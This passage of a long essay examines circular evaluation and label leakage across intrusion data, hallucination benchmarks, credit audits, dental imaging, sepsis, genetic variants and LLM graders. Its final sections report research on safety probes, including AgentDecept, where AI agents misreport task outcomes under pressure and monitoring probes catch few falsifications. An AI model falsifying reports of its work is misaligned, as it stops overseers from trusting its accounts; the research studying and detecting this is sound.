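The two datasets also need different remedies. The labels in Edge-IIoTset are correct because the people who built it launched the attacks themselves. The problem is inconsistent spelling in the inputs, and once that is fixed, the same labels can serve as a fair test. In the water data, the problem was the label itself, so cleaning the columns could not fix it. The spelling differences in Edge-IIoTset are also an accident of how someone compiled the dataset, like the patient numbers in Hagmann and Riezler's example, so testing on traffic from another network would expose the problem.

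Text can carry the same kind of clue without any columns. In the HaluEval benchmark, a model has to tell accurate answers from hallucinated ones, which contain made-up content. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) describes each answer by six surface features, such as its length and its number of negations and hedging words. A logistic regression on these features reached an AUC of 0.973 without using the questions. Hallucinated answers average 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for accurate ones. HaluBench, a later benchmark, took 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval, and those examples have the same flaw.

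Answer length isn't part of the definition of a hallucination, so this pattern reflects how someone wrote the examples, as the spelling of zero did. An auditor can't delete the length of a sentence, so Namjoo and colleagues remove examples instead. They tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions with one true and one false answer each, where the six features had an AUC of 0.715. Their program repeatedly drops the pair that most strengthens the surface pattern, then restores any pairs that don't strengthen it. It kept 476 of 790 pairs and lowered the AUC to 0.528.

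### Rules that need several columns

An audit that scores columns one at a time can miss a circular label, as it would in the office table. As before, carbon dioxide is over its limit in 30% of rows and dust in 10%, independently, so 37% of rows are "poor". Of these, 81% have carbon dioxide over the limit and rank above every "good" row. The other 19% have the same spread of carbon dioxide as the "good" rows, so they rank above a "good" row half the time. The AUC of carbon dioxide is therefore 0.81 + 0.19/2, or about 0.905, and the same calculation gives 0.635 for dust. A lookup with the best single cut-off has an L* of 0.81 for carbon dioxide and 0.27 for dust. An auditor who flags columns with an AUC or an L* above 0.95 would pass both columns, although together they determine every label.

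For *PaMIR*, Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) assembled 19 public datasets for predicting which borrowers will default. They initially dropped any column with an AUC above 0.95. In the records of Bondora, a lender in Estonia, Finland and Spain, 31 columns contain information from after the lending decision, and this rule removed only one of them. The other 30 together predicted default perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000, whereas the 46 columns that the lender knew when it made its decision reached 0.768.

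A ranking measure such as AUC can also miss information in a single column. In a table of loans to American small businesses, the length of the loan in months has an AUC of 0.881, which would pass an AUC check. But loans that ran to their full term have lengths in whole years. Among loans whose length is a multiple of 12 months, 3.6% defaulted, compared with 87.7% of the rest.

PaMIR now has eight automatic checks, each written for a leak that its developers had seen or could imagine. One looks for patterns in divisibility by 6, 10 or 12. Another tests whether a missing value by itself predicts default. A check for rule-generated labels flags any category that has at least 30 rows, a default rate of at least 90%, and at least half of all defaults. Each check has an artificial dataset containing the leak, to confirm that the check detects it, and a harmless one that it must not flag.

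The audit rejected seven datasets outright. It rejected HMEQ, a table of home-equity loans, because a rule had generated its label. The curators of BeyondArena, a general benchmark, later retired HMEQ too. They had found clusters of near duplicates, and they had also found that missing values and number formats separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.953. Liashkov and colleagues consider this consistent with a rule-generated label. The differences in number format could equally come from someone merging two files, as in Edge-IIoTset.

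The office table would still pass all eight checks. Its defining columns are numbers, not categories, and neither has an AUC above 0.95. Both readings are also known in time, so they would pass PaMIR's most important safeguard, which removes columns the lender couldn't have known when making the decision.

Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, compares checking columns one at a time with testing them all together. Korkmaz planted four kinds of leak in simulated medical data with no real signal. The single-column check, which flags an AUC above about 0.95, found only a near copy of the outcome. The joint test flagged 74% of runs with a planted leak and 6% of clean ones. One of the four leaks carried no information about the outcome in this setting, so 74% is close to the best possible result.

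When Korkmaz then added a real signal, the joint test flagged the data every time, even when it was clean. The test detects that the inputs predict the outcome, which should also be true in a good dataset. The additive-model test from the previous section also checks for inputs that become useless once the defining ones are present, but it is less reliable for rules that aren't sums.

### Honest predictors that look like leaks

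Single-column scores, like the additive-model test, can't tell a perfect medical test from a leak. Galal acknowledges that a genuine predictor can look like an artefact and adds a narrower check for whether two spellings of a missing value occur under different labels. Such a difference is hard to explain as real detection, because how a program writes a missing value can't be a symptom of an attack. But the check finds only this one artefact. On a rebuilt version of Edge-IIoTset with uniform spelling, no column had a separation rate above 0.029, and four of the six models still averaged 99.88% accuracy over the two classes under a random split. Some of that accuracy may be real detection, and some may come from having packets of the same attack in both the training and test sets. When Galal held out all normal traffic from the one device that controls machinery, the random forest's accuracy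 fell to 50.8%, about chance.

Negation in TruthfulQA is a more doubtful case. It accounts for most of what the surface features reveal, and the AUC falls to 0.592 without it. But the questions concern popular misconceptions, so the right answer is often "no", as Namjoo and colleagues note. By removing the pairs that fit the pattern, they may also have removed some good questions.

In each of these cases, the score only helps the auditor choose which columns to examine. Liashkov and colleagues have replaced their old threshold with the question of whether the lender could have known each column's value when making the decision. For a circular label, the equivalent question is whether anyone used the column to decide the label.

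### How large ordinary leaks are

Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured how much five common mistakes add to a score. Sharma trained three kinds of model on eight datasets with five random splits each, and compared every faulty run with a correct one on the same split, for 600 comparisons.

| Mistake | Average gain in AUC (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Replacing categories with their average label before splitting | 2.42 |
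| Choosing inputs with the help of test labels | 1.93 |
| Copying a fifth of the test rows into the training set | 1.52 |
| Rescaling inputs before splitting | −0.01 |
| Filling gaps with medians before splitting | −0.11 |

The mistakes that matter are the ones that expose test labels. One is replacing a category with its average label when the average includes the test rows. Each test row's own label then counts toward the average, and it counts more when the category has fewer rows. In a separate run with logistic regression, the gain from this mistake was 5.87 points for categories of about two rows and 0.61 for categories of about fifty.

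The results varied considerably around these averages. On one dataset, the first mistake added 9.79 points. On five of the eight datasets, the correct models already had an AUC above 0.95, which left little room for gain.

By comparison, Bondora's AUC was 23 points higher with the 30 later columns than with only the information the lender had. In a study of ovarian cancer, Korkmaz added three features partly derived from the outcome, and the AUC rose by 9.3 points. Neither figure measures the effect of inputs that define the label. Sharma's benchmark doesn't either, because it explicitly excludes features that stand in for the label. Its method couldn't easily include them. Sharma subtracts the score of a correct run from the score of a faulty one, and the old water label allows no correct run because removing the defining columns leaves the model with no inputs.

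## Published studies checked against independent labels

Sharma could measure ordinary leaks because the labels stayed the same while the training procedure changed. To measure the effect of circular labels, researchers have to keep the model the same and replace the labels with ones from a source that doesn't depend on the model's inputs. Few have done so, and most of the published evidence consists of counts of studies that lacked independent labels, along with a few cases in which researchers tested the same or similar models against a second set of labels.

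### Dental X-rays

Infection in a tooth's root canal can inflame and destroy the bone around the tip of the root. Dentists call this apical periodontitis, and on an X-ray it appears as a dark patch. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, went through the methods of 44 studies of AI models for this disease and recorded where the labels came from:

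| Source of the label | Models reading X-rays | Models reading CT scans |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's reading of the same image | 23 | 10 |
| Impossible to determine | 1 | 0 |
| A CT scan of the same tooth | 5 | 0 |
| Tissue under a microscope | 1 | 0 |
| Outcome of treatment years later | 2 | 0 |
| A mixture | 1 | 1 |

In 34 of the 44 studies (77%), the label was a reading of the same image or had no identifiable source. Eight studies (18%) had an independent label, but two of these used treatment outcomes after three or nine years, which test prognosis rather than detection. These percentages may not hold for the whole field. Alkhattab and Bokhary searched only PubMed, and no second person repeated the screening or coding. They used a language model to help with the coding and checked its classifications against sentences from each paper.

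Labels from the same image can do harm because experts can't reliably see the disease on an X-ray. In a study of human cadavers, where researchers could examine the tissue itself, readers of a single digital X-ray found 27% of the disease and readers of CT scans found 89%. In another study, two specialists who read 1,717 X-rays disagreed on 22% of the teeth.

Researchers have tested one family of commercial products against both kinds of label. In a study of 60 teeth, the labels came from an expert and a trainee who read the same X-rays as the product, and its sensitivity was 92.3%. *The detection of apical radiolucencies in periapical radiographs* covered 339 teeth and used labels from CT scans that two root-canal specialists read blind. The product's sensitivity was 47.9%, while clinicians reading the X-rays reached 65.3%.

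Alkhattab and Bokhary present this pair only as an illustration, because the two studies also differ in sample, design and conditions. The clinicians' result allows a rough estimate of how much of the gap between the two scores the labels could explain. If the two readers in the smaller study would also have found 65.3% of the disease visible on CT, a product that finds 92.3% of what they find would detect at least 0.923 × 0.653, or 60%, of that disease. It detected 47.9%. Lesions that readers miss could therefore explain about 32 of the 44 points. At least 12 points must have another cause, such as harder cases in the larger study or chance in the smaller one.

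### Independence, accuracy and construct validity

Alkhattab and Bokhary distinguish three properties of a reference standard. A standard is independent if the people who decide the label have no access to the model's inputs. It is accurate if it is usually right about the disease. It has construct validity if it records the condition the model is supposed to detect.

A CT scan read blind is independent of the X-ray, but CT missed about a tenth of the disease in the cadavers. A label can lack construct validity even when every reader agrees on it. For example, "dark patch present" also covers cysts and tumours that don't come from an infected tooth and can require entirely different treatment. These cysts and tumours made up 5.6% of 1,611 lesions in one series and 42.4% of 236 surgical biopsies in another.

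The model and the reader make the same mistakes because they depend on the same image, which doesn't show some of the lesions. Hiding the model's output from the reader would not prevent this. The problem is not incorporation bias in the strict sense, because Alkhattab and Bokhary found no study among the 44 in which the model's own output had influenced the label.

They also calculate what a reported sensitivity would mean if the model did nothing but reproduce a human reader's labels:

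true sensitivity = Se × H + (1 − Sp) × (1 − H)

Se and Sp are the model's sensitivity and specificity against the reader's labels, and H is the share of diseased teeth that the reader finds. The first term covers the diseased teeth the reader found. The second covers those the reader missed, on the assumption that the model flags them only as often as other teeth the reader called healthy. With a reported sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 98% and a reader who finds 27% of the diseased teeth, the true sensitivity is 0.243 + 0.015, or about 26%. If the reader finds 55%, as in a clinical study that used CT as the standard, the true sensitivity is about 50%.

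The reported figures are compatible with very different models, so this calculation is a scenario and not a correction. About 5% of teeth worldwide have the disease, according to an estimate in *The detection of apical radiolucencies in periapical radiographs*. Suppose 500 of 10,000 teeth are diseased, and a reader finds 135 of them (27%) and raises no false alarms. The model flags 90% of those 135, or about 122, and 2% of the other 9,865, or about 197. Its true sensitivity is 24% if none of those 197 teeth is diseased and 64% if all of them are. If only 200 of the 10,000 teeth were diseased and the reader still found 27% of them, the model could have found every one the reader missed, and its true sensitivity could be as high as 97%. The test therefore can't show whether the reported 90% is too high or too low.

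### When agreement is the aim

Alkhattab and Bokhary accept that a same-image label is adequate when the target is a finding in the image. If a developer claims that a model marks dark patches on X-rays as an expert would, an expert's marks on those X-rays are the right standard. It becomes a problem when the developer, or somebody citing the study, describes the result as detection of apical periodontitis. According to Alkhattab and Bokhary, the higher figure then goes into cost-effectiveness calculations as if it were sensitivity to the disease.

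The same reasoning applies to labels computed from a formula. A hospital may want software that fills in the official organ-failure score from a patient's record, in which case it should test whether the software's output agrees with the official definition. If the record contains every measurement in a usable form, a few lines of ordinary code can compute the score without a trained model. A model becomes useful when the measurements appear only in free text, or when it has to estimate the score from cheaper measurements. In the second case, agreement with the official score is informative as long as the cheaper measurements aren't themselves part of the formula.

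Researchers can also keep their results and rename them. Alkhattab and Bokhary recommend the term "concordance with expert reading" for same-image studies. The review *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation* similarly treats all its estimates, for both doctors and AI models, as exploratory measures of agreement with the existing way of classifying patients.

### Sepsis

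The count for sepsis is higher, but we can learn less from it about the consequences. Hagmann and colleagues report that 21 of the 22 studies reviewed in *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* (Moor, Rieck and colleagues, 2021) defined their labels by rules such as Sepsis-3. They add that the models in the review, and those in a 2019 public competition on early sepsis prediction, received measurements that the definition uses.

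The count shows that the problem could affect 21 of the 22 studies. It doesn't show whether their scores are inflated, or by how much, because it involved no re-scoring. Any inflation may be modest in some of them, for two reasons.

The models in the review make forecasts, so part of the label depends on measurements taken after the forecast. Forecasts can still be partly circular. Hagmann and colleagues write that they "believe" their conclusions extend to forecasts, but their experiments all used inputs and labels from the same time. How much circularity inflates a forecasting model's test score depends on how far ahead the model forecasts and how quickly the patient changes.

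Giving a model half of a label's definition may also improve its fit very little. In the Mannheim data, suspected infection almost determined the Sepsis-3 label by itself, and an additive model that received the organ-failure score but not suspected infection reached a fit of only 6%.

Researchers would need sepsis labels from another source to measure the inflation directly. *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction* (2019) attributes the reliance on rules to the lack of such labels, and proposes using clinicians' judgement instead. *Ensembling Neural Networks for Improved Prediction and Privacy in Early Diagnosis* (2022) describes a questionnaire that collects this judgement. Senior intensive-care doctors gave each patient a daily working diagnosis on a five-point scale that ended in septic shock, using their experience and opinion as well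 as clinical criteria. No formula can reproduce these labels exactly. But the doctors had presumably seen the same blood results as the model would, so their diagnoses are not fully independent of its inputs.

### Harmful genetic variants

Geneticists have studied circular evaluation for longer than researchers in most other fields and have developed tests for it. A missense variant is a change in DNA that replaces one amino acid in a protein with another. Some cause disease and many are harmless. Laboratories classify these variants as pathogenic or benign and submit the classifications to ClinVar, a public database. Many computer programs are designed to predict these classifications, and researchers often use ClinVar or similar databases to both train and test them.

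Grimm and colleagues distinguished two types of circularity in such tests. In type 1, some of the test variants are also in the training data. This is the same fault as duplicate rows, and deleting the overlap fixes it. In type 2, the test variants are new but come from genes that are also in the training data, and the known variants in many genes are nearly all pathogenic or nearly all benign. The program can then score well by learning one label for each gene and ignoring the variant. Type 2 more closely resembles the problem of the inspector who dislikes warm rooms, because the training and test labels both reflect the same choices about which genes and variants to study.

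Qorri, Takács and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Performance of Prediction Algorithms*, measured the effect of type 1 circularity on seven programs by comparing a test set that contained none of the programs' training variants with one that contained some. The median AUC was 0.81 without the overlap and 0.87 with it. The median Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.46 and 0.55 respectively. The top program also differed between the two sets. Because the sets contain different variants, part of the difference in scores may be that one set was easier. Developers don't always publish their training data, which can make it impossible to remove every overlap.

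Another way to avoid type 1 circularity is to test programs on variants that laboratories classified after the programs were built. *Evaluation of in silico algorithms for use with ACMG/AMP clinical variant interpretation* (Ghosh, Oak and Plon, 2017) compared 25 programs and found the order of the best five hardly changed on newer variants.

### Tests for gene-level labels

The usual test for type 2 circularity uses balanced genes, which have equal numbers of pathogenic and benign variants. A program that gives every variant in a gene the same label can score 100% on genes whose variants all have one label, but it gets exactly half right on balanced genes. Ghosh and colleagues found a clear drop in performance on balanced genes for the program FATHMM and signs of the same problem in three others.

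In *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data*, Rastogi, Chung and colleagues (2025) ran a larger and more recent test, scoring 60 programs on 10,456 variants that entered the ClinVar or HGMD database between November 2021 and April 2023. They also built a baseline that gives every variant in a gene the same score, the share of that gene's previously known variants labeled harmful. The baseline had an AUC of 0.74, about as good as the best measure of how little a variant's position in the DNA has changed during evolution.

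Many of the programs that combine other programs' scores did worse on a subset with balanced genes, while programs that had not trained on disease labels did not. Rastogi and colleagues point out that balancing may remove real information as well as bias, because some genes tolerate changes better than others. The drop is therefore an upper estimate of the effect of type 2 circularity, unless balancing also makes the variants harder to judge in some other way.

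A less reliable test compares a program's results on "mixed" genes, which have both kinds of variant, with its results on "pure" genes, which have only one kind. In *Enhancing missense variant pathogenicity prediction with protein language models using VariPred*, Lin, Wells and colleagues (2024) report a Matthews correlation of 0.466 on mixed genes and −0.145 on pure ones for VariPred. They conclude that type 2 does not affect it. But the negative correlation means VariPred did worse than guessing on pure genes, which is strange for a good predictor and raises doubts about the test set. *Predicting deleterious missense genetic variants via integrative supervised nonnegative matrix tri-factorization* reports that its program's sensitivity fell on pure genes but one version's specificity rose from 0.67 to 0.90, which is also hard to interpret.

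Lin and colleagues' other results suggest that VariPred benefits somewhat from familiar genes. Its correlation was 0.714 on their ClinVar test set and 0.623 on the subset with balanced genes. When they retrained it so that no test protein closely resembled a training protein, the correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.65, although the AUC fell only from 0.93 to 0.91. A user who wants predictions for well-studied genes may reasonably prefer the higher figures, but the lower ones are better estimates for a gene that nobody has studied.

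### Inputs that help decide a variant's label

Neither type covers cases where laboratories use a program's inputs or output to decide the label. For example, several programs use allele frequency, which measures how common a variant is in the population, as an input. Allele frequency also helps decide some of the labels, because under the guidelines of two American professional bodies, ACMG and AMP, a variant with a frequency above 5% is benign unless there is a special reason to think otherwise.

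Rastogi and colleagues removed these common variants from their test. The best programs that used frequency still had an AUC of 0.92, against 0.88 for the best that did not, partly because the remaining benign variants were more common than the pathogenic ones. One program, BayesDel, comes in versions with and without frequency. The version with frequency did better overall but worse at telling very rare benign variants from pathogenic ones, a task doctors often face when a patient has a rare disease.

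A test set can also introduce circularity by itself. Barbosa, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical significance of genetic variation in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy*, compared 39 programs on three sets of variants linked to a heart disease and took care to exclude type 1 circularity. For two of the sets, they chose the benign variants from those with a frequency above 0.1%. Variants that cause the disease are usually much rarer, so a cut-off at 0.1% would probably separate the two classes almost perfectly. ClinPred, which ranked among the top five programs, uses frequency as an input. It also did well on the third set, whose benign labels came from ClinVar, so the frequency cut-off can't fully explain its rank.

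The guidelines also let laboratories count computer predictions as supporting evidence if all the programs they consult agree. In an earlier study that Ghosh and colleagues cite, laboratories used such evidence for 39% of pathogenic verdicts and 18% of benign ones. A program can therefore be scored as correct for agreeing with a verdict it helped to produce, which is incorporation bias in the strict sense. Testing on newer variants doesn't remove this bias and may increase it, since more recent recommendations allow some programs' predictions to count as stronger evidence.

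We don't know how much this inflates the scores. The predictions don't determine the verdicts, since Ghosh and colleagues found 773 benign variants, 10.5% of the benign variants in their data, that all five of the most commonly used programs had called harmful. The program AlphaMissense didn't train on disease labels, and its scores became public only in September 2023. Laboratories had classified all the variants in Rastogi and colleagues' test by April 2023, so they can't have consulted AlphaMissense. It still had an AUC of 0.88, equal to the best of the combined programs that didn't use frequency. The laboratories may have helped it indirectly, because its scores may resemble those of older programs that they did consult.

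Rastogi and colleagues ask databases to record which evidence supported each verdict, so that future testers can leave out variants whose labels relied on predictions. Labels from laboratory experiments that measure whether a variant damages the protein would be more independent. But *Variant effect prediction tools assessed using independent, functional assay-based datasets* notes that suitable experiments exist for only a minority of proteins and are often too expensive to run on a large scale.

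### Scientific metadata

The largest fall in score in any of these studies comes from a US Department of Energy database of scientific reports, each labelled with broad subject categories and more specific keywords. Vasquez (2026), in *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification*, trained models to assign both from a report's title and description. He tested them against the database's own labels and then against labels for 1,000 reports that he had checked by hand. For comparison, he also trained and tested models on medical articles whose subject terms come from professional curators.

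The scores are micro-F1, which is F1 calculated over all pairs of documents and labels together:

| Training labels → test labels | Broad categories | Specific keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Database → database | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Database → checked by hand | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Curated → curated (medical articles) | 0.95 | 0.83 |

The fall from 0.54 to 0.03 may not be due to circularity alone, because Vasquez also changed the scoring procedure. The test that gave 0.54 limited a model's output to its 100 highest-scoring keywords, while the test that gave 0.03 had no such limit. Vasquez acknowledges the change and says the fall is too large for it to explain, but he didn't run both tests under the same procedure. The models in the two rows also differ.

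Another of Vasquez's results suggests that the procedure matters a great deal. On the checked keywords, the model with a micro-F1 of 0.03 had a ranking score of 0.58, so it tended to place correct keywords near the top of its list. Suppose each report has one correct keyword. The ranking score is then the average of 1 divided by that keyword's position. A keyword in any position but the first contributes at most 0.5, so an average of 0.58 requires the correct keyword to be first for at least 16% of reports. A model that assigned only its first choice would therefore have a micro-F1 of at least 0.16, more than five times the reported score. Much of the collapse may come from the cut-off for assigning a keyword, which Vasquez chose using the database's labels. The ranking score could also be too generous, since common software for calculating it assigns a perfect score to any report with no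 correct keyword.

Vasquez made the checked labels alone, and nobody measured whether a second person would have agreed with them. The official list that guided him covers the broad categories, but for specific keywords, he and the database's indexers could easily choose different words for the same report without either being wrong. Every such difference would count against the model.

The fall from 0.64 to 0.37 on broad categories is more credible, because there are fewer categories and an official list of them. But a neural language model scored the 0.64, while a simpler model that counts words scored the 0.37. A model similar to the word-counting one scored 0.61 against the database's labels, so comparing 0.61 with 0.37 is fairer.

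The high scores on medical articles don't settle why performance fell either. Vasquez takes them as a sign that the models are capable and that mismatched labels caused the fall. But the models were trained and tested on the curators' labels, the same arrangement that produced the 0.64 and 0.54, so they could have learned the curators' habits too. The articles and subject terms are also different, so the task may be easier.

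### Reading a gap between two sets of labels

A model can score many points lower on a second set of labels even if the first set isn't circular. Suppose the original labels are perfect and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 90% on them. It scores only 74% on new labels that are right 80% of the time, if their errors are independent of the model's. The 16-point fall comes entirely from errors in the new labels.

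The mix of cases can have a larger effect. *Diagnostic Performance of AI-Based Cloud Software Regarding the Detection of Endodontic Findings* tested software on CT scans of 358 root-filled teeth. The software found 33.6% of lesions smaller than a millimetre and at least 80% of those between 1 and 5 millimetres. Suppose it finds 80% of the larger lesions, and the software and the kind of label stay the same. Its sensitivity would be 71% in a sample where a fifth of the lesions are under a millimetre and 43% in one where four fifths are, a difference of 28 points.

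A small gap doesn't prove that the original labels were sound, either. If two more experts read the same dental X-rays, they would probably confirm much of what the first two saw, but all four would miss the lesions that the X-rays don't show.

A fair comparison needs the same model, the same cases and the same scoring procedure for both sets of labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio's experiment with blended digits met these conditions. Scoring the old labels against the new ones also helps. Suppose a model agrees with the old labels 95% of the time, and the old labels agree with carefully checked new ones 75% of the time. If the model also agrees with the new labels 75% of the time, it is no more accurate than the labels it learned from. If it reaches 79%, it is right in most of the cases where it disagrees with the old labels. Vasquez could have made this comparison for his 1,000 reports, because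 the database already had labels for them.

Counts such as 34 of 44 dental studies or 21 of 22 sepsis studies include no comparison with independent labels. Readers can use them to identify which published scores to question, but can't estimate how inflated a field's scores are by combining these counts with the 44-point gap from one commercial product.

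## Labels written by language models

Checking labels by hand is slow, so many researchers now use a large language model (LLM), a program such as GPT or Gemini that reads and writes text. This program, usually called an LLM judge or grader, reads a document or another model's answer and labels it, for example as "relevant", "harmful" or "deceptive". If the model under test makes the same mistakes as the grader, those mistakes raise its score, as in the example of the inspector who dislikes warm rooms. This can happen when the grader also wrote the training labels, when the system under test uses the grader to choose or order its outputs, or when the two models were developed from the same earlier model. The test isn't circular in the way the office table is, because no formula links the grader's labels to the text.

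### One hundred yes/no items

Suppose a grader labels 100 yes/no items and gets 20 wrong. A student model, trained on other labels from the same grader, repeats 15 of those errors and makes 5 of its own on items the grader got right. The two disagree on ten items, which are the five grader errors the student avoided and the five errors the student made on its own. The student therefore scores 90 against the grader's labels, although it is right on 80.

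A second model is also right on 80 items, but its errors are independent of the grader's. On average, both are right on 64 items and both are wrong on 4. Each item has only two possible answers, so the model and the grader agree whenever both are wrong, and the model scores about 68. The two models are equally accurate, but their scores differ by 22 points. An independent model that was right on 90 items would score only 74.

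### How often models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

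Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each company as a grader, treating its answers as correct. This raised the scores of models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company, and lowered the scores of more accurate ones. Suppose the grader misses 20 of 100 questions, and a weaker model misses the same 20 and 20 more. If the two models give the same wrong answer to 12 of the shared 20, the weaker model scores 72 instead of 60. A stronger model that misses only ten of the grader's 20 loses credit for the ten it got right. If its errors match the grader's at the same rate, it gains credit for about six of them and scores 86 instead of 90.

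A panel of graders helps less than one might expect because graders tend to make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten graders, and a higher one among the most accurate. In the 100-item example, a correlation of 0.21 would raise the second model's expected score from 68 to about 75. Correlated errors also make a unanimous vote less reliable. If three graders are each wrong 20% of the time and err independently, their unanimous verdicts are wrong 1.5% of the time. With a correlation of 0.21, they are wrong nearly 6% of the time, assuming that the correlation arises because some items are harder than others and that difficulty follows a beta distribution. In up to 28% of the paper's comparisons between systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored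 shared errors.

Automatic graders may share errors if they agree with each other more than with people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found this pattern even between language models and a different kind of automatic grader. But the graders may also have read the instructions more literally than people do, or people may have disagreed among themselves, and the paper's data can't distinguish between these and other possible causes.

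### A grader inside the system it grades

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) lists recurring faults in the use of language models to evaluate search systems. The first is "circularity", which the paper defines as leaking the evaluation signal into the system. The paper demonstrates this with entries to a 2024 task at TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. Human assessors and a language-model grader called Umbrela had both judged how relevant the documents were.

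Dietz and colleagues took the 60 best entries and made a second version of each by sorting its documents by Umbrela's grades. They scored both versions against Umbrela's labels and the human assessors' labels with NDCG, a measure that equals 1 when the most relevant documents come first. The two sets of labels gave opposite rankings for 8% of pairs of original entries and 18% of pairs of sorted versions. Among the top 20 sorted versions, the rank correlation was 0.44, which corresponds to opposite rankings for about 28% of pairs. Twelve sorted versions scored above 0.95 with Umbrela's labels and between 0.68 and 0.72 with the human ones.

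The sorting improved the systems even according to the human labels. Umbrela is useful as part of a search system, but it can't then measure how much that system has improved. The demonstration is an extreme case because the same labels both sorted and scored the documents. One of the original entries was a milder case. That system included a language-model grader, and it scored 0.81 with Umbrela's labels and 0.63 with human labels.

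### Preference leakage

Language models often write the answers that other models learn from. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model used as a grader favours models trained on its own answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral and Qwen, on each set of answers. They then paired the trained models and asked each of the three original models which one's answer was better.

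For each student, they compared its win rate when its own teacher judged with the average of its win rates under the two teachers:

excess = (own teacher's rate − average rate) / average rate

The preference leakage score is the mean of this excess over the two students. If the GPT-4o student wins 62% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 38% when Gemini judges, the average is 50% and the excess is 24%. The actual score for that pair of teachers, with Mistral as the student, was 23.6%. Li and colleagues then varied how closely the grader was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

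| Relation of the writer to the grader | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer learned from the grader's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer learned from the grader's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The second and third rows matter most in practice because a developer may not know which model wrote the text used to train its data source. The score also rose steadily with the share of machine-written training data, with no threshold below which the increase disappeared.

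Much of the effect comes from style. In a later run, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to neutralise their style, and neutralising the format had almost the same effect. The graders couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier correctly identified a student's teacher, out of three, 82% of the time. The score was 23.6% when students imitated a teacher's answers and 5.2% when they learned from the teacher's preferences between pairs of answers.

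With GPT-4o and Llama as the two teachers, however, the score was close to zero for both students. Those graders may still have been biased, because the score compares two graders and can't detect a bias they share. Li and colleagues therefore also used comparisons that people had judged. GPT-4 was the grader, and some of the models being compared, such as Vicuna, had been trained on GPT output. GPT-4's rate of wrongly preferring the related model was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of wrongly preferring the other one. Changing the prompt didn't help, but calibrating the grader with a held-out set reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

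### Classifiers trained and tested on a grader's labels

Safety researchers build classifiers that monitor language models for traits such as deception or harmfulness. One kind is the activation probe, a small classifier whose input is the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice.

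GPT-4o wrote the training texts, then rated each text's stakes and its own confidence from 1 to 10. The researchers discarded texts with stakes of 4 to 7 or confidence below 8. For testing, they used GPT-4o to label six existing datasets, most of them written by people, and filtered them in the same way. The probe that performed best on their development data had an average AUC of 0.916 on the test sets.

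This figure measures how well the probe separates texts that GPT-4o confidently labelled high-stakes from those it confidently labelled low-stakes. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the probes "may simply learn to replicate GPT-4o's specific interpretation", but give two reasons for trusting the result. People who labelled samples of the data agreed substantially with GPT-4o, sometimes more than with each other, and GPT-4o's labels correlated with some dangerous behaviours that others had identified independently.

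Both are evidence that the labels are reasonable, but neither measures how often the probe is right when GPT-4o is wrong. Handwritten prompts revealed faults that the average score did not. The probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". Discarding the doubtful texts probably made the test easier than real monitoring.

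Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, reused the training data and 2,984 of the test conversations, along with their labels. They describe the conversations as a new kind of data for the probe. The texts do differ in kind, since the training examples are single invented messages and the test examples are real exchanges. But GPT-4o labelled both, so testing on the conversations can't reveal a mistake that it makes in both sets.

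A grader's labels are more credible when it has to check them against a record of events. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on simulated everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing an inbox, under pressure to misreport. Its grader, Gemini 3.8 Flash, could label a report as falsification only if it cited a claim and contradicting evidence from the record of what the software had done. For example, a report that all the emails were deleted is easy to judge when the record shows that the agent deleted none.

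Zhang and colleagues then trained probes on these labels. The falsification probe had an AUC of 0.979 on 332 transcripts. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled the transcripts, wrote additional training dialogues and was also one of the nine models tested. It voted three times on each transcript, which reduces random errors but not consistent ones. It did not obviously favour its own transcripts, which it gave the second-highest deception rate of the nine models, 16.5%.

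Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probe to its activations rather than to those of the agents that wrote the reports. The score therefore shows that the activations of a model reading the transcripts contain enough information to pick out the reports that Gemini judged false. It isn't evidence of access to the agent's intentions, and Zhang and colleagues define deception by behaviour, not intent. The AUC also isn't enough for practical use. With a threshold set for false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 19% of the falsifying transcripts.

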